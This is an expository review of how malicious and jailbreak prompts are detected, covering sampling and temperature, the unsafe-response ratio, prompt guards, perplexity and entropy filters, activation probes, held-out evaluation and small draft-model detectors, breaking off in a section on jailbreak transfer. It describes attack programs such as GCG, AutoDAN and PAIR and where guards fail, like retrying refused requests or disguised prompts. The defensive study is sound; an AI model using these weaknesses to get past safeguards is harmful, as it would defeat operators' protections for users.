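# Detecting malicious prompts from the distribution of a model's outputs

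## Prompts, sampled answers and what a guard has to decide

A large language model is a program that answers a user's prompt by continuing the text. The companies that run these models forbid some kinds of output, such as instructions for making weapons or help with fraud, and train the models to decline requests for it. This training does not always work, and some people write prompts to get the forbidden output, so the companies add a guard, a separate layer of software that tries to recognise and block those prompts or the answers they produce.

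Most guards read a text once and classify it. A smaller family of detectors uses the fact that a model can give different answers to the same prompt. Suppose a model answers a recipe question harmlessly in all 100 samples, but gives unsafe answers to an odd-looking prompt in 7 of 100. The frequency of unsafe answers is then evidence about the prompt, and the quality of that evidence depends partly on what causes the answers to vary.

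### How one prompt gets many answers

A model generates text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, usually of tens or hundreds of thousands. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes how the model does this one token at a time. The model takes in all the text so far and computes a raw score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one. A separate routine, the decoder, picks one token and appends it to the text, and the process repeats with the longer text.

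Temperature is a setting that reshapes the probabilities before the decoder picks. If zᵢ is the raw score of token i and T is the temperature, the probability of that token is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Hydari and Iqbal work through a toy customer-service model with four candidate tokens and raw scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0:

| Candidate token | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
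|---|---|---|---|
| Look up order | 86.9% | 63.7% | 45.3% |
| Escalate case | 8.7% | 20.2% | 25.5% |
| Ask to clarify | 4.3% | 14.2% | 21.4% |
| Deny request | 0.1% | 1.9% | 7.9% |

The scores are the same in every column, yet changing the setting alone raises the frequency of a denial from about one draw in a thousand to about eight in a hundred. This matters a good deal for any detector that relies on rare answers appearing in the sample. A greedy decoder always takes the most likely token, whatever the setting. A sampling decoder draws tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, often after removing the least likely ones. Top-p sampling, for example, keeps only the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen share.

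Each token the model draws becomes part of the text it continues, so one early draw can change the rest of the answer. The probability of a complete answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and the probabilities of all possible answers make up the prompt's output distribution. This distribution is too large to list, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10⁹³ continuations of twenty tokens. A detector can only sample some answers and examine them, or inspect the token probabilities at a few steps.

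Contrary to a common belief, a higher temperature does not always make answers more varied. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) gives a toy model with a two-token vocabulary in which raising the temperature, over part of the range, makes whole answers less varied. Systems apply temperature one token at a time, so flattening the first token's probabilities can send more answers down a branch where later tokens vary little. The toy example does not show how often this happens in real models.

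Setting the temperature to zero, which in practice means greedy decoding, does not guarantee that a model's outputs are repeatable. Servers process requests in batches, and the make-up of a batch changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers, so rounding differs in the last digit. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that this difference can swap the top two tokens when their scores nearly tie. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) ran each prompt five times at temperature zero. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, returned identical text all five times for 73.4% of the prompts, while Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B did so for only 17.6%.

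A model may also refuse a harmful prompt in one sample and comply in another. Larsen sent 876 plainly harmful requests to four open models, twenty times each across four temperatures and five random seeds, and had another model label every answer as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18–28% of the prompts received more than one label. When a model complied at least once, the median expected number of tries before it did so was two, so an attacker who is refused can often ask again and succeed. The study tested small models and undisguised requests, and the exact percentages probably do not carry over to the largest models, but the mechanism is the same.

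### Jailbreaks and the programs that write them

A malicious prompt is one written to obtain output that the model's rules forbid, whether or not it succeeds. A jailbreak is a malicious prompt worded to get past the model's safety training. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of jailbreak guardrails, defines the attacker's goal as finding the prompt that maximises the probability that a judge rates a randomly sampled answer as harmful. Under this definition, a jailbreak works on some share of sampled answers, which can be small.

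Researchers mostly test detectors on jailbreaks that software produces in bulk, often using GCG, AutoDAN or PAIR. GCG (greedy coordinate gradient) uses a model's gradients to optimise a string of tokens, usually unreadable, that the attacker appends to the request. AutoDAN evolves readable wordings with a genetic algorithm. PAIR has a second language model repeatedly rewrite the prompt based on the target's replies. Wang and colleagues also cover jailbreaks that people write by hand, disguise through encoding or translation, or spread over several turns.

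A detection rate on one family of attacks is weak evidence about another, so the choice of test set matters. For example, a simple filter that measures how improbable a text is can detect GCG's gibberish, but it is of little use against attacks written in fluent prose.

### Where a check can sit

The target model is the one that answers the user. A check can run before the model starts writing, while it writes, or after it finishes.

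Operators usually screen prompts before the target runs with a prompt guard, a classifier whose only input is the prompt. If the guard blocks a prompt, the target doesn't have to generate an answer. A response guard runs after the target has finished and can check the prompt and answer together. In *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models*, Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues (2026) explain that the answer supplies context the prompt lacks, but the target has to generate it in full even if the guard then rejects it.

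Checking an answer only at the end also suits chat products poorly, because they show text as the model produces it. Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026), in *HaloGuard 2.0*, point out that a user may already have read the harmful part before the guard reaches a verdict, while holding back the whole answer loses the speed of streaming. A guard can instead score the answer during generation and cut it off when it becomes harmful, but the right moment is hard to judge. The opening words of an answer about a chemical, for example, may lead to a refusal, a textbook overview or a working procedure. The guard may stop an answer that would have stayed harmless, or stop a harmful one only after the user has seen the dangerous part.

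Operators combine checks on the prompt with checks on the answer. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a guard that labels the prompt, then each token of the answer as it appears. At Anthropic, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, use a single classifier that checks the prompt alone, then repeatedly checks the growing answer together with the prompt, because some answers look harmless on their own. OpenAI's system card for its GPT-5.6 models also lists safeguards that stop unsafe answers during generation and block some outputs in real time.

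The timing of a check and the text it reads are separate choices. A check that runs before the target model can still read answers if something else writes them first. Cai and colleagues use a draft model, which is much smaller than the target and answers the prompt only for inspection.

### The unsafe-response ratio

Suppose a detector draws b answers to one prompt and passes each to a response guard. Write ℓᵢ = 1 if the guard labels answer i unsafe and ℓᵢ = 0 if it labels it safe. The unsafe-response ratio is the mean of these yes/no labels:

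r = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓ_b) / b

The ratio estimates a probability, p: the chance that a fresh answer to this prompt, from this model at these settings, gets the label "unsafe". Like any estimate from a sample it comes with an error. If the answers are independent draws, the standard error (the typical distance between r and p) is

√( p(1 − p) / b )

For p = 0.2 and b = 20, the error is about 0.09, so a prompt that gets unsafe answers a fifth of the time will often have a measured ratio between 0.1 and 0.3. Halving the error takes four times as many answers.

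In practice p is unknown, so r has to be used in the formula instead. *Position* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025), a paper on error bars for model evaluations, shows that this fails when every label in a small sample agrees, because r is then 0 or 1 and the formula returns an error of zero even though p is still uncertain. This is the usual case for a detector, since most harmless prompts draw no unsafe answers. Twenty safe answers in a row are still compatible with a p of roughly 0.15. The paper recommends intervals that stay reliable when r is at or near 0 or 1, such as the Wilson score interval.

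The formula's standard error is only a rough guide for the drafts that Cai and colleagues generate. They combine top-p sampling with beam search, which keeps the most probable continuations in parallel, so the drafts are not independent draws. The value of p also includes the guard's own mistakes. Larsen found that two judge models agreed on 89.1% of about 35,000 answers. One of them gave mixed labels to the same answer on 9 of the 154 prompts where Qwen 2.5 had repeated itself word for word.

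The refusal rate is calculated the same way as the unsafe-response ratio, but it counts the answers in which the model declines. The two need not add up to one, because a model can answer safely without declining, or open with an apology and then give the procedure anyway.

### Thresholds and the two kinds of error

A detector blocks a prompt when its signal exceeds a threshold. In their main tests, Cai and colleagues set the threshold at 0.15 and drew 20 drafts. Three unsafe drafts only equal the threshold, so blocking takes four. If the drafts are independent and each has a 0.2 chance of being unsafe, four or more will be unsafe only about 59% of the time. Sampling error therefore lets such a prompt through on about four attempts in ten, even though its true rate is above the threshold.

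Chen (2026), in *Computational Safety for Generative AI*, casts the whole task as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is that the prompt is legitimate, the alternative is that it tries to get past the safeguards, and the signal is the test statistic. To choose a threshold one needs the benign baseline, meaning the values that the signal takes on a reference set of harmless prompts. The quality of the resulting detector then comes down to four counts. The ones below are invented:

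| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious prompts | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Benign prompts | 18 | 882 | 900 |

The detection rate is the share of malicious prompts that the detector flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The remaining 20% is the miss rate. The false-alarm rate is the share of benign prompts that it flags, here 18 of 900, or 2%. Overall accuracy is 96.2%, which is less impressive than it sounds because a detector that never flagged anything would be 90% accurate on the same prompts.

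Lowering the threshold can raise the detection rate and the false-alarm rate but never lower them. A detection rate is therefore of very little use on its own, and a fair comparison fixes the false-alarm rate first. Cunningham and colleagues do this by setting their classifiers to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of ordinary chatbot conversations. A different reference set could have given a different threshold for the same nominal 0.1%.

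### Malicious by intent or by effect

The row label "malicious" in such a table can refer to what the sender wants or to what the prompt does to a model. Chen's formulation uses both senses. Its alternative hypothesis concerns an attempt, which is a matter of the sender's intent, but the judge used as ground truth evaluates the prompt and the answer together, so its label also depends on how the model responded.

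In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI grade intent from the prompt alone and safety from the answer. They class intent as benign, dual-use (seemingly legitimate, but harmful if the answer is detailed enough) or malicious. They admit that intent is fairly subjective and that their classifier calls some arguably dual-use prompts malicious. In *OpenSafeIntent*, Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) built 115 sets of prompts in which the task stays the same while the stated purpose changes from benign to dual-use to malicious. Lenin and colleagues note that a harmful request can get a harmless answer, and the reverse. For example, a model asked for arson techniques may describe how investigators study fires, and a model that over-answers may give dangerous detail in reply to an innocent question.

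Detectors differ in whether they measure a prompt's intent or its effect. A prompt guard estimates intent, or at least apparent intent. The unsafe-response ratio measures effect, but only on the model that wrote the answers. The refusal rate falls between the two, because it is calculated from outputs but reflects how the model classified the request.

The scoring has the same ambiguity. Wang and colleagues report separate rates for malicious prompts that get past the guard and for attacks that also get harmful output from the target. A clumsy jailbreak that every model always refuses is malicious in intent but not in effect. A detector that counts unsafe answers has therefore missed an attack under the first definition, while a prompt guard that blocks the jailbreak has raised a false alarm under the second.

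## The case for judging the prompt alone

A guard that reads only the prompt can stop an attack whether or not it would have worked, and many attacks don't work. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, used PAIR to disguise 417 harmful requests and sent them to Llama 2 7B, which gave harmful answers to 25% of them. Llama Guard, an open guard model from Meta, flagged 75% of the same prompts. At least half of the prompts therefore failed against Llama 2 7B but were flagged anyway. Someone whose attack fails can reword it and try again, so a failed attempt is a useful early warning, which a detector that only counts unsafe answers may miss.

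A classifier that judges only the prompt also reaches its verdict before the target model starts to answer, so users never see part of a harmful answer before it is blocked. The classifier needs only one pass over the prompt. It gives the same prompt the same score each time, apart from rounding differences, regardless of which answer the target samples. This also means that if it misses a malicious prompt once, it will miss that prompt every time.

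All of this assumes that the text of a prompt gives enough away, and researchers have looked for the evidence in several places.

### Improbable wording

The simplest filters, which can catch GCG's gibberish, measure how improbable a text is. For a prompt of T tokens x₁ … x_T, the perplexity is

PP = exp( −(1/T) Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁) )

where p is the probability that a language model gives to each token after the ones before it. If every token has a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. The less probable the text, the higher its perplexity. A short burst of gibberish can disappear in the average of a long prompt, and windowed perplexity deals with this by scoring blocks of, say, ten tokens and keeping the worst block.

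Newer attack programs optimise for fluency as well as harm. Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, collected 1,012 prompts in which one of five such programs had added a suffix to a harmful request. They compared these with 1,012 harmless prompts chosen to have the same spread of perplexity as the fluent attacks. On six open models, plain perplexity had an AUROC between 0.46 and 0.51. AUROC is the probability that a random malicious prompt scores higher than a random benign one, so a perfect detector gets 1 and a coin toss gets 0.5. Matching the prompts on perplexity guarantees a score near 0.5, so the test shows that perplexity can fail completely, but not how often malicious and harmless prompts in real traffic have such similar perplexity.

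Their own detector tracks entropy, which measures how unsure the model is about the next token:

Hₜ = −Σᵥ p(v | x₁ … xₜ₋₁) log p(v | x₁ … xₜ₋₁)

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. The baseline comes from the system prompt, the operator's fixed instructions that precede each user's message. The detector takes the median entropy over those instructions, μ, and a robust measure of its spread, σ. It then converts the entropy at each token of the user's message to zₜ = (Hₜ − μ)/σ and keeps a running sum that cannot fall below zero:

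Wₜ = max(0, Wₜ₋₁ + zₜ − k)

The constant k is zero in the main tests. The detector flags the prompt once W reaches a threshold. Starting from W = 0, one odd token with z = 3 followed by six tokens at −0.5 brings W back to 0, while forty tokens in a row at +0.5 raise it to 20. The last point at which W was zero estimates where the suffix begins.

The detector's F1 score, which combines the detection rate with the share of flagged prompts that are malicious, was 0.77–0.85 depending on the model. The best windowed perplexity filter reached 0.74–0.83. On Llama 2 7B, Alshaalan and Rodrigues also tried replacing entropy with each token's improbability in the running sum, and F1 rose from 0.82 to 0.87. The detector's advantage over the filter therefore comes mainly from the running sum. They kept entropy because the system prompt provides a natural baseline for it.

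About a fifth of the alarms on Llama 2 7B fell on harmless prompts. Since the pools of attacks and harmless prompts were the same size, the false-alarm rate was very roughly 20% on a deliberately hard benign set. More basically, malicious requests without a suffix have about the same entropy as harmless ones, so the detector finds tampering but reveals little about what the user is asking for. The paper proposes running Llama Guard only on prompts that the entropy detector flags. A plainly worded request for a bomb recipe would then tend to skip the guard, and this arrangement was tested only on suffix attacks and harmless prompts.

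### Distance from typical safe prompts

*Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) presents T3, a detector that looks for unusual meaning instead of unusual wording. T3 models safe prompts and flags any prompt that is far from them in meaning. This gives it a benign baseline without sampling any output, and training it requires no examples of attacks.

The reference set holds about 40,000 safe prompts from three public collections. Three embedding models turn each prompt into a vector, placing prompts with similar meanings close together. T3 draws a ball around each reference prompt that reaches to its k-th nearest neighbour, then records whether any ball contains the new prompt and how many do. It also draws a ball around the new prompt and records whether any reference prompts fall inside and what share of them do. Each embedding model therefore yields four numbers, for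 twelve in all. A density model fitted to these numbers for safe prompts then scores how unusual the new prompt's numbers are. By the paper's definition, the ball around a new prompt reaches to its neighbours among the other prompts under test, so its score depends partly on which prompts are tested with it.

Ganguly and colleagues compare detectors by setting each one's threshold to catch 95% of the harmful texts and reporting the resulting false-alarm rate. On two collections of hateful and offensive language, one version of T3 flagged only 2.0% and 3.5% of safe prompts. When the harmful texts came from HarmBench and JailbreakBench, two standard sets of harmful requests, it flagged 58.5% and 45.4% of safe prompts. Llama Guard 3 had a false-alarm rate of 36% on HarmBench when they used its probability of "unsafe" as the score.

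T3 is based on the theory that an attack must depart from natural language, but a request for malware can be an ordinary English sentence close to many harmless questions about software. T3's good results at separating hateful texts from safe prompts may also partly reflect a difference in genre. The hateful texts are largely social-media posts, while the safe prompts are instructions to a chatbot, held out from the same collections that T3 was fitted to.

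### Guards trained on labelled examples

Llama Guard and Prompt Guard, both from Meta, are the best-known classifiers trained on labelled text. Llama Guard is a language model fine-tuned to label prompts and answers safe or unsafe by comparing them with a list of forbidden categories. Prompt Guard is much smaller and is meant to detect jailbreaks and prompt injections (instructions hidden in a document or email that an AI system processes). It may let through a harmful request that is worded plainly, because it isn't designed to detect those.

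Guard models' training sets grew from 13,997 examples for the first Llama Guard in 2023 to 1.19 million for Qwen3Guard in 2025, according to *TRACE* (2026), a safety evaluation benchmark. Model size seems to matter less. In *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), which compares 15 guards including its own, the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard beats the 12-billion-parameter Llama Guard 4 on every accuracy score. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen guard has the highest detection rate, 84%, in *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, which covers 14 guards and 79,331 samples. That benchmark treats detection as the critical measure on the grounds that missed harm is worse than a false alarm, an argument that is weaker for a service whose traffic is almost all harmless.

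Xin and colleagues tested filters on their 417 harmful requests, without any disguise, and on 417 harmless prompts on matching topics. Llama Guard caught 96% of the harmful requests and wrongly flagged 6% of the harmless prompts. OpenAI's moderation service caught 77% and wrongly flagged 5%, while OpenAI's reasoning model o3, used as a classifier, caught 99% and wrongly flagged 14%. Prompt Guard flagged every prompt in both sets, so its perfect detection rate doesn't show that it can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. One harmless prompt that the filters flagged asked for a tutorial on how bomb technology has evolved.

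Guard models detect fewer malicious prompts when the request is disguised. Among prompts aimed at Mistral 7B, Llama Guard caught 58% of those from DrAttack, which splits a request into innocent-looking parts, and 43% of those from CodeChameleon, which hides it inside a programming task. Newer guards do better on some jailbreaks. The one in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) misses only 3.3% of the malicious prompts in a collection called WildJailbreak and wrongly flags 9.05% of the benign ones. The collection has only about 210 benign prompts, so that is about 19 mistakes.

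Reported false-alarm rates for what appears to be the same guard can differ severalfold. In *HE-Guardrail* (2026), Llama Guard flags 2.2% of 1,000 prompts from OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that sound harmful. Ganguly and colleagues report 14.8% for the smallest Llama Guard 3 on OR-Bench, compared with 22–25% for T3. Much of the gap between the two Llama Guard rates is probably because Ganguly and colleagues required every detector to catch 95% of harmful prompts, while *HE-Guardrail* used the guard's verdicts unadjusted. Artificial Analysis, which tests AI models, notes in a comparison produced in partnership with NVIDIA that guard models have no common evaluation standard.

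### Probes on the target model

A language model computes large vectors of numbers, called activations, as it processes a prompt. A probe is a small classifier that takes these activations as input. The model has to process the prompt anyway, so the probe adds very little computation, and it classifies the prompt before the model generates the first token of its answer. But it needs access to the model's internals, which customers of closed models lack.

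The usual probe takes the activation vector h at the end of the user's message and computes

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

where training on labelled prompts sets the weights w and the constant b. For Llama 3.1 8B, h has 4,096 entries. Probes of this kind often reach an AUROC above 0.99 in published tests, which would nearly settle the case for judging the prompt alone if the figure held up on unfamiliar prompts.

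### Holding out whole datasets

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026), of the security company Zenity, tested whether it does. Fomin pooled 18 public datasets with about 105,000 samples, 47% of them malicious. The datasets include plain harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections, attempts to extract hidden information, and harmless text such as Enron emails. Merging two closely related datasets left 17 for the main test, of which six are entirely malicious and five entirely benign.

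The standard procedure mixes all the data, trains on part of it and tests on the rest. A classifier can then score well by recognising the source of a prompt. For example, if every prompt formatted like an Enron email is benign, the classifier can label those prompts by their format alone. Fomin instead left out one dataset at a time, trained on the others and tested on the one left out. For the probe on Llama 3.1 8B, AUROC fell from 0.996 under the standard procedure to 0.912 with datasets held out. It fell by 8.0 points on Google's Gemma 3 27B, and by 15.4 and 16.5 points on two small Qwen models.

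Six of the datasets come with official test splits, which allows a comparison of accuracy on each (the two columns use different samples from the same dataset):

| Dataset | Content | Official test split | Whole dataset held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav | Jailbreaks, hijacked instructions, benign prompts | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Mosscap | Attempts to extract a password | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Qualifire | Jailbreaks, role-play, benign prompts | 95.8% | 77.8% |
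| Enron | Ordinary emails | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| deepset | Injections, benign prompts | 80.2% | 77.7% |
| SafeGuard | Manipulated context, benign prompts | 97.9% | 96.7% |

At the same threshold, the probe falsely flagged 17.4% of Enron, which is all benign, but only 0.4% of Dolly, a set of everyday instructions. Detection was just as uneven. The probe caught 90.8% of AdvBench and 42.8% of HarmBench, although both consist of harmful requests. It caught 98.9% of one set of injections on Llama 3.1 8B and none on the smallest Qwen. An operator who tunes a threshold on familiar data can't predict either error rate on a new source of prompts.

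In datasets that are all benign or all malicious, the source gives away the label, but this doesn't fully explain the problem. The gap was still 12.5 points on five datasets that mix benign and malicious prompts.

Fomin also looked for the shortcuts. A classifier using features of the activations identified which of the 18 datasets a prompt came from 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing. Of the 50 features with the most weight in the malicious-prompt classifier, 14 lost more than half their weight when a particular dataset was left out of training. Deleting those 14 changed the AUROC by a tenth of a point, apparently because other features compensated. Fomin doesn't claim that the shortcuts cause the gap. Seven standard remedies, such as reweighting the datasets or removing the directions that identify them, changed accuracy by between −1.75 and +0.7 points.

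About half of the malicious samples are injections hidden in emails, code or tool outputs, so the pooled figures say less about jailbreaks typed by a user. The paper also compares the probe with Meta's guards by type of attack, after moving the probe's threshold to match each guard's false-alarm rate:

| Share detected | Prompt Guard 2 | Probe at the same rate | Llama Guard 3 | Probe at the same rate |
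|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 36.7% | 45.8% | 97.4% | 63.9% |
| Jailbreaks | 48.5% | 20.4% | 28.9% | 55.6% |
| Injections in emails, code and tables | 37.3% | 20.5% | 27.4% | 60.4% |
| Attempts to extract secrets | 100.0% | 11.5% | 15.2% | 54.1% |
| False-alarm rate | 0.4% | 0.4% | 3.0% | 3.0% |

Llama Guard is excellent at detecting the plain requests it was built for but catches fewer than a third of the jailbreaks. The probe does better than Llama Guard on everything except plain requests, but at a false-alarm rate of 0.4% it does worse than Prompt Guard on those same prompts. This newer Prompt Guard rarely flags ordinary prompts, whereas the one Xin and colleagues tested often flagged harmless prompts about sensitive topics. The two studies used different versions and different benign prompts, and they don't show which difference matters more.

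### Do probes detect harm or phrasing?

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) reached a harsher conclusion in an earlier study, *False Sense of Security*. They trained each probe on one benign and one malicious dataset. Accuracy exceeded 98% on held-back prompts from the same two datasets but fell to between 0% and 30.5% on HarmBench, which the probes had not seen. A naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short phrases, did nearly as well as the probes on familiar data, so high scores there don't require any understanding of harm.

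They then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each malicious prompt while keeping its grammar, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63–92% of the resulting harmless prompts. When GPT-4o also reworded these prompts, the probes mostly classified them correctly. Probes also flagged 40–80% of harmless questions with alarming vocabulary, such as how to kill a Python process. The probes had evidently learned to detect phrasing and trigger words.

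Training on only two datasets makes such shortcuts very easy to learn, though, and broader training seems to help. On Llama 3.1 8B, these probes caught 15–42% of AdvBench, compared with 90.8% for Fomin's probe, which also wasn't trained on AdvBench but was trained on 16 other datasets. For HarmBench, the figures are 7.5–29% and 42.8%. The comparison is rough because the classifiers differ somewhat.

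David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, tried to improve probes by appending a short instruction to the user's message, telling the model to begin its response by classifying the input as malicious or benign. The probe takes the activations at the end of this instruction. The system then discards the instruction, so the answer to the user stays the same. They again tested on whole held-out datasets and found an improvement in 22 of 27 combinations of model and dataset, with an average gain of up to about 4 points of AUROC.

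The meaning of the two labels hardly affected this ranking. Asking Llama to classify the input as "A" or "B", with no explanation, gained 3.6 points, against 3.8 for "malicious" or "benign", so the gain doesn't depend on attack vocabulary in the added text. Merely telling Llama to read the message carefully gained nothing. David and Fomin do not, however, claim that the probe detects harmfulness itself.

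The real labels matter once false alarms have to be rare. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the average detection rate over the nine datasets with malicious prompts was:

| Model | No added instruction | "Malicious" or "benign" |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31% | 51% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 30% | 35% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 18% | 42% |

With the meaningless labels, Llama's rate fell to about 23%. The averages also obscure failures on individual datasets. On Mosscap's password attacks, for example, adding the instruction reduced detection on Qwen from 14.9% to 0.5%. A prompted probe clearly improves on an ordinary one, but at this false-alarm rate even the best of the three misses about half of the malicious prompts from a source it hasn't seen.

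## The case for counting unsafe answers from a small draft model

Classifiers that read only the prompt do much worse on kinds of prompts that were missing from their training data. Cai and colleagues instead have a very small model answer the prompt several times, and a guard reads those answers before the target model starts.

A model's answer can help a guard model detect a malicious prompt, as one jailbreak in their paper shows. The jailbreak surrounds a request for a panic-inducing fake news story with garbled text about a theoretical chemical reaction. Llama Guard 2 rated the prompt alone as safe. Llama 3 70B answered it with a list of tips, starting with a sensational headline, and Llama Guard 2 rated the prompt and answer together as unsafe.

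A jailbreak that a program wrote for a much larger model won't always work on a small one, but Cai and colleagues argue that it doesn't have to work every time to be detected. When they drew 20 drafts per prompt, harmless prompts almost always had an unsafe-response ratio of zero, while the ratios for jailbreaks formed a long tail reaching up to 1. A jailbreak that produces unsafe drafts only a tenth of the time would therefore still look different from a recipe question. They call any non-zero ratio, even one unsafe draft in 20, a strong sign of malicious intent.

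### Toxic continuations of harmless text

The practice of sampling many outputs for one prompt is older than jailbreak detection. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, collected about 100,000 half-sentences from web pages and had five language models continue each of them 25 times, for up to 20 tokens. A commercial classifier called Perspective scored every prompt and continuation for toxicity, roughly the probability that a reader would find the text rude or disrespectful. The table gives the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations scored 0.5 or more:

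| Model | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 90% | 60% |
| GPT-2 | 88% | 48% |
| GPT-3 | 87% | 50% |
| CTRL, web style | 85% | 50% |
| CTRL, Wikipedia style | 82% | 44% |

Gehman and colleagues used these counts to study the models, not to judge prompts. But the table also shows how well a crude detector would work if it flagged a prompt whenever any of 25 continuations was toxic. With GPT-3, it would catch 87% of the toxic prompts and falsely flag half of the others. Some innocuous prompts that drew toxic continuations from every model contained an opening quotation mark or began a stock phrase such as "full of". *GLaM* (2021), which introduced a Google model of that name, used the same prompts with longer continuations. Even prompts with low toxicity were very likely to draw at least one toxic continuation in 25.

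A draft model that rarely produces unsafe text raises fewer false alarms but misses more attacks. After further training on non-toxic text, GPT-2 produced a toxic continuation for 23% of the non-toxic prompts, down from 48%, and for 59% of the toxic prompts, down from 88%.

These percentages show why a detector can't assume that harmless prompts have a ratio of zero. The percentages themselves don't apply to jailbreak detection, because half a sentence constrains a model's output much less than a complete request does, and rude text is more common than instructions for making bombs.

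### From twenty drafts to a verdict

Cai and colleagues built two versions of their detector, using OPT-125M and SmolLM-135M as the draft models. Each has less than 1/500 as many parameters as the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 that the detector protects. The draft model writes b answers to the incoming prompt in one batch. Llama Guard 2, which is much larger at 8 billion parameters, then reads the prompt with each answer and labels the pair safe or unsafe. If the unsafe-response ratio exceeds the threshold, the user gets a refusal and the target model never runs. Otherwise, the target model answers, and nothing checks its answer.

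With the 20 drafts and the threshold of 0.15 used in the main tests, blocking takes four unsafe drafts. The deployed rule therefore doesn't block a prompt for a single unsafe draft in 20, which the paper presents as a warning sign. Because drafts come in whole numbers, the minimum share of unsafe drafts needed to block can also vary slightly with the number of drafts, b. Blocking takes one unsafe draft when b is 5, two when b is 10, and four when b is 20 or 25.

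A refusal by the draft model also counts as a sign of a harmful prompt, so the detector compares the combined share of unsafe responses and refusals with its threshold. A draft model that recognises an attack and refuses 20 times gets the same score as one that complies 20 times. Only safe answers, including irrelevant ones, lower the score. Counting refusals is sensible, but the ratios that Cai and colleagues plot for harmless and malicious prompts include only the responses that the guard labels unsafe, so they don't show how much refusals add.

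Counting refusals probably adds little with OPT-125M, which was never trained to decline requests as chat models are. *OPT* (2022), which introduced this family of models, reports the same toxicity test on the largest version. That version was more likely to produce toxic text than GPT-3 or Google's PaLM, and the paper suggests that unmoderated social-media text in the training data was the cause. This tendency would be a serious defect in a chatbot but may help in a draft model, since users never see the drafts.

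### Which jailbreaks carry over to small models

The malicious prompts all derive from 50 harmful requests in seven categories. Attack programs turned these into about 30,000 jailbreaks against the target models Llama 3 70B, Qwen 1.5 72B and Phi-3-medium. Six small models, with 125 million to about a billion parameters, generated the drafts, which totaled 4.23 million across the study.

The test is less varied than these numbers suggest. Each combination of request and target has 200 jailbreaks, but many are presumably successive versions of one attack, because the programs revise a prompt over many rounds. The 50 requests also overlap. Three are about hacking into a government database, and three are about making a bomb or homemade explosive.

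Cai and colleagues measure how often a jailbreak carries over with a transfer rate:

TR = (1/N) Σⱼ [ (1/b) Σᵢ (Lⱼ ∧ ℓⱼᵢ) ]

Here N is the number of jailbreaks, Lⱼ is 1 if the large model's answer to jailbreak j is unsafe, and ℓⱼᵢ is 1 if the small model's i-th draft is unsafe. The symbol ∧ means "and", so a draft counts only if both it and the large model's answer are unsafe. The text describes the transfer rate as the share of successful jailbreaks that also work on the small model. That description fits the formula only if all N jailbreaks worked on the large model. If N includes failed attacks, a low transfer rate may just mean that the attack rarely worked on the large model.

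With a single draft per jailbreak, GCG's prompts had transfer rates of up to 88%. The highest rates were for prompts written against Llama 3 and Phi-3 and tested on OPT-125M and SmolLM-135M. AutoDAN's rates peaked at 53% and were mostly below 20%. Its prompts for Phi-3 hardly transferred, but this is one of the results that are hard to interpret because the formula is ambiguous.

Size alone doesn't explain which small models are sensitive. SmolLM2-135M is newer than SmolLM-135M and the same size, yet GCG's prompts worked on it much less often. The detector uses the two most sensitive models of the six, and its test draws on the same 50 requests and attack programs. Some of their advantage may be specific to that material, so a test on new requests could give weaker results.

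Transfer rates also varied with the topic of the request and the model the prompt was originally written against. They often exceeded 60% for hacking, violence, theft and misinformation, and were generally lower for cyberbullying, illegal drugs and fraud. This ranking is not very reliable, because the drug category contains only two requests, one of which is about encouraging dangerous behaviour such as drunk driving. Prompts about violence written against Llama 3 or Phi-3 transferred to the two most sensitive small models 70–90% of the time, but those written against Qwen 1.5 often transferred less than 20% of the time.

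### Why a small model answers

The small model may produce an unsafe draft because the jailbreak exploits a weakness that the two models share, or because the small model answers harmful requests even without a jailbreak.

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, provide evidence that models share weaknesses. They ran 10,329 jailbreaks on 20 open models, sampled ten answers for each pairing and had another model score each answer from 0 to 1 for how harmful and helpful it was. The mean of the ten scores is the jailbreak's strength on that model, a measure similar to the unsafe-response ratio but based on graded scores. The highest of the ten determines whether the jailbreak succeeded.

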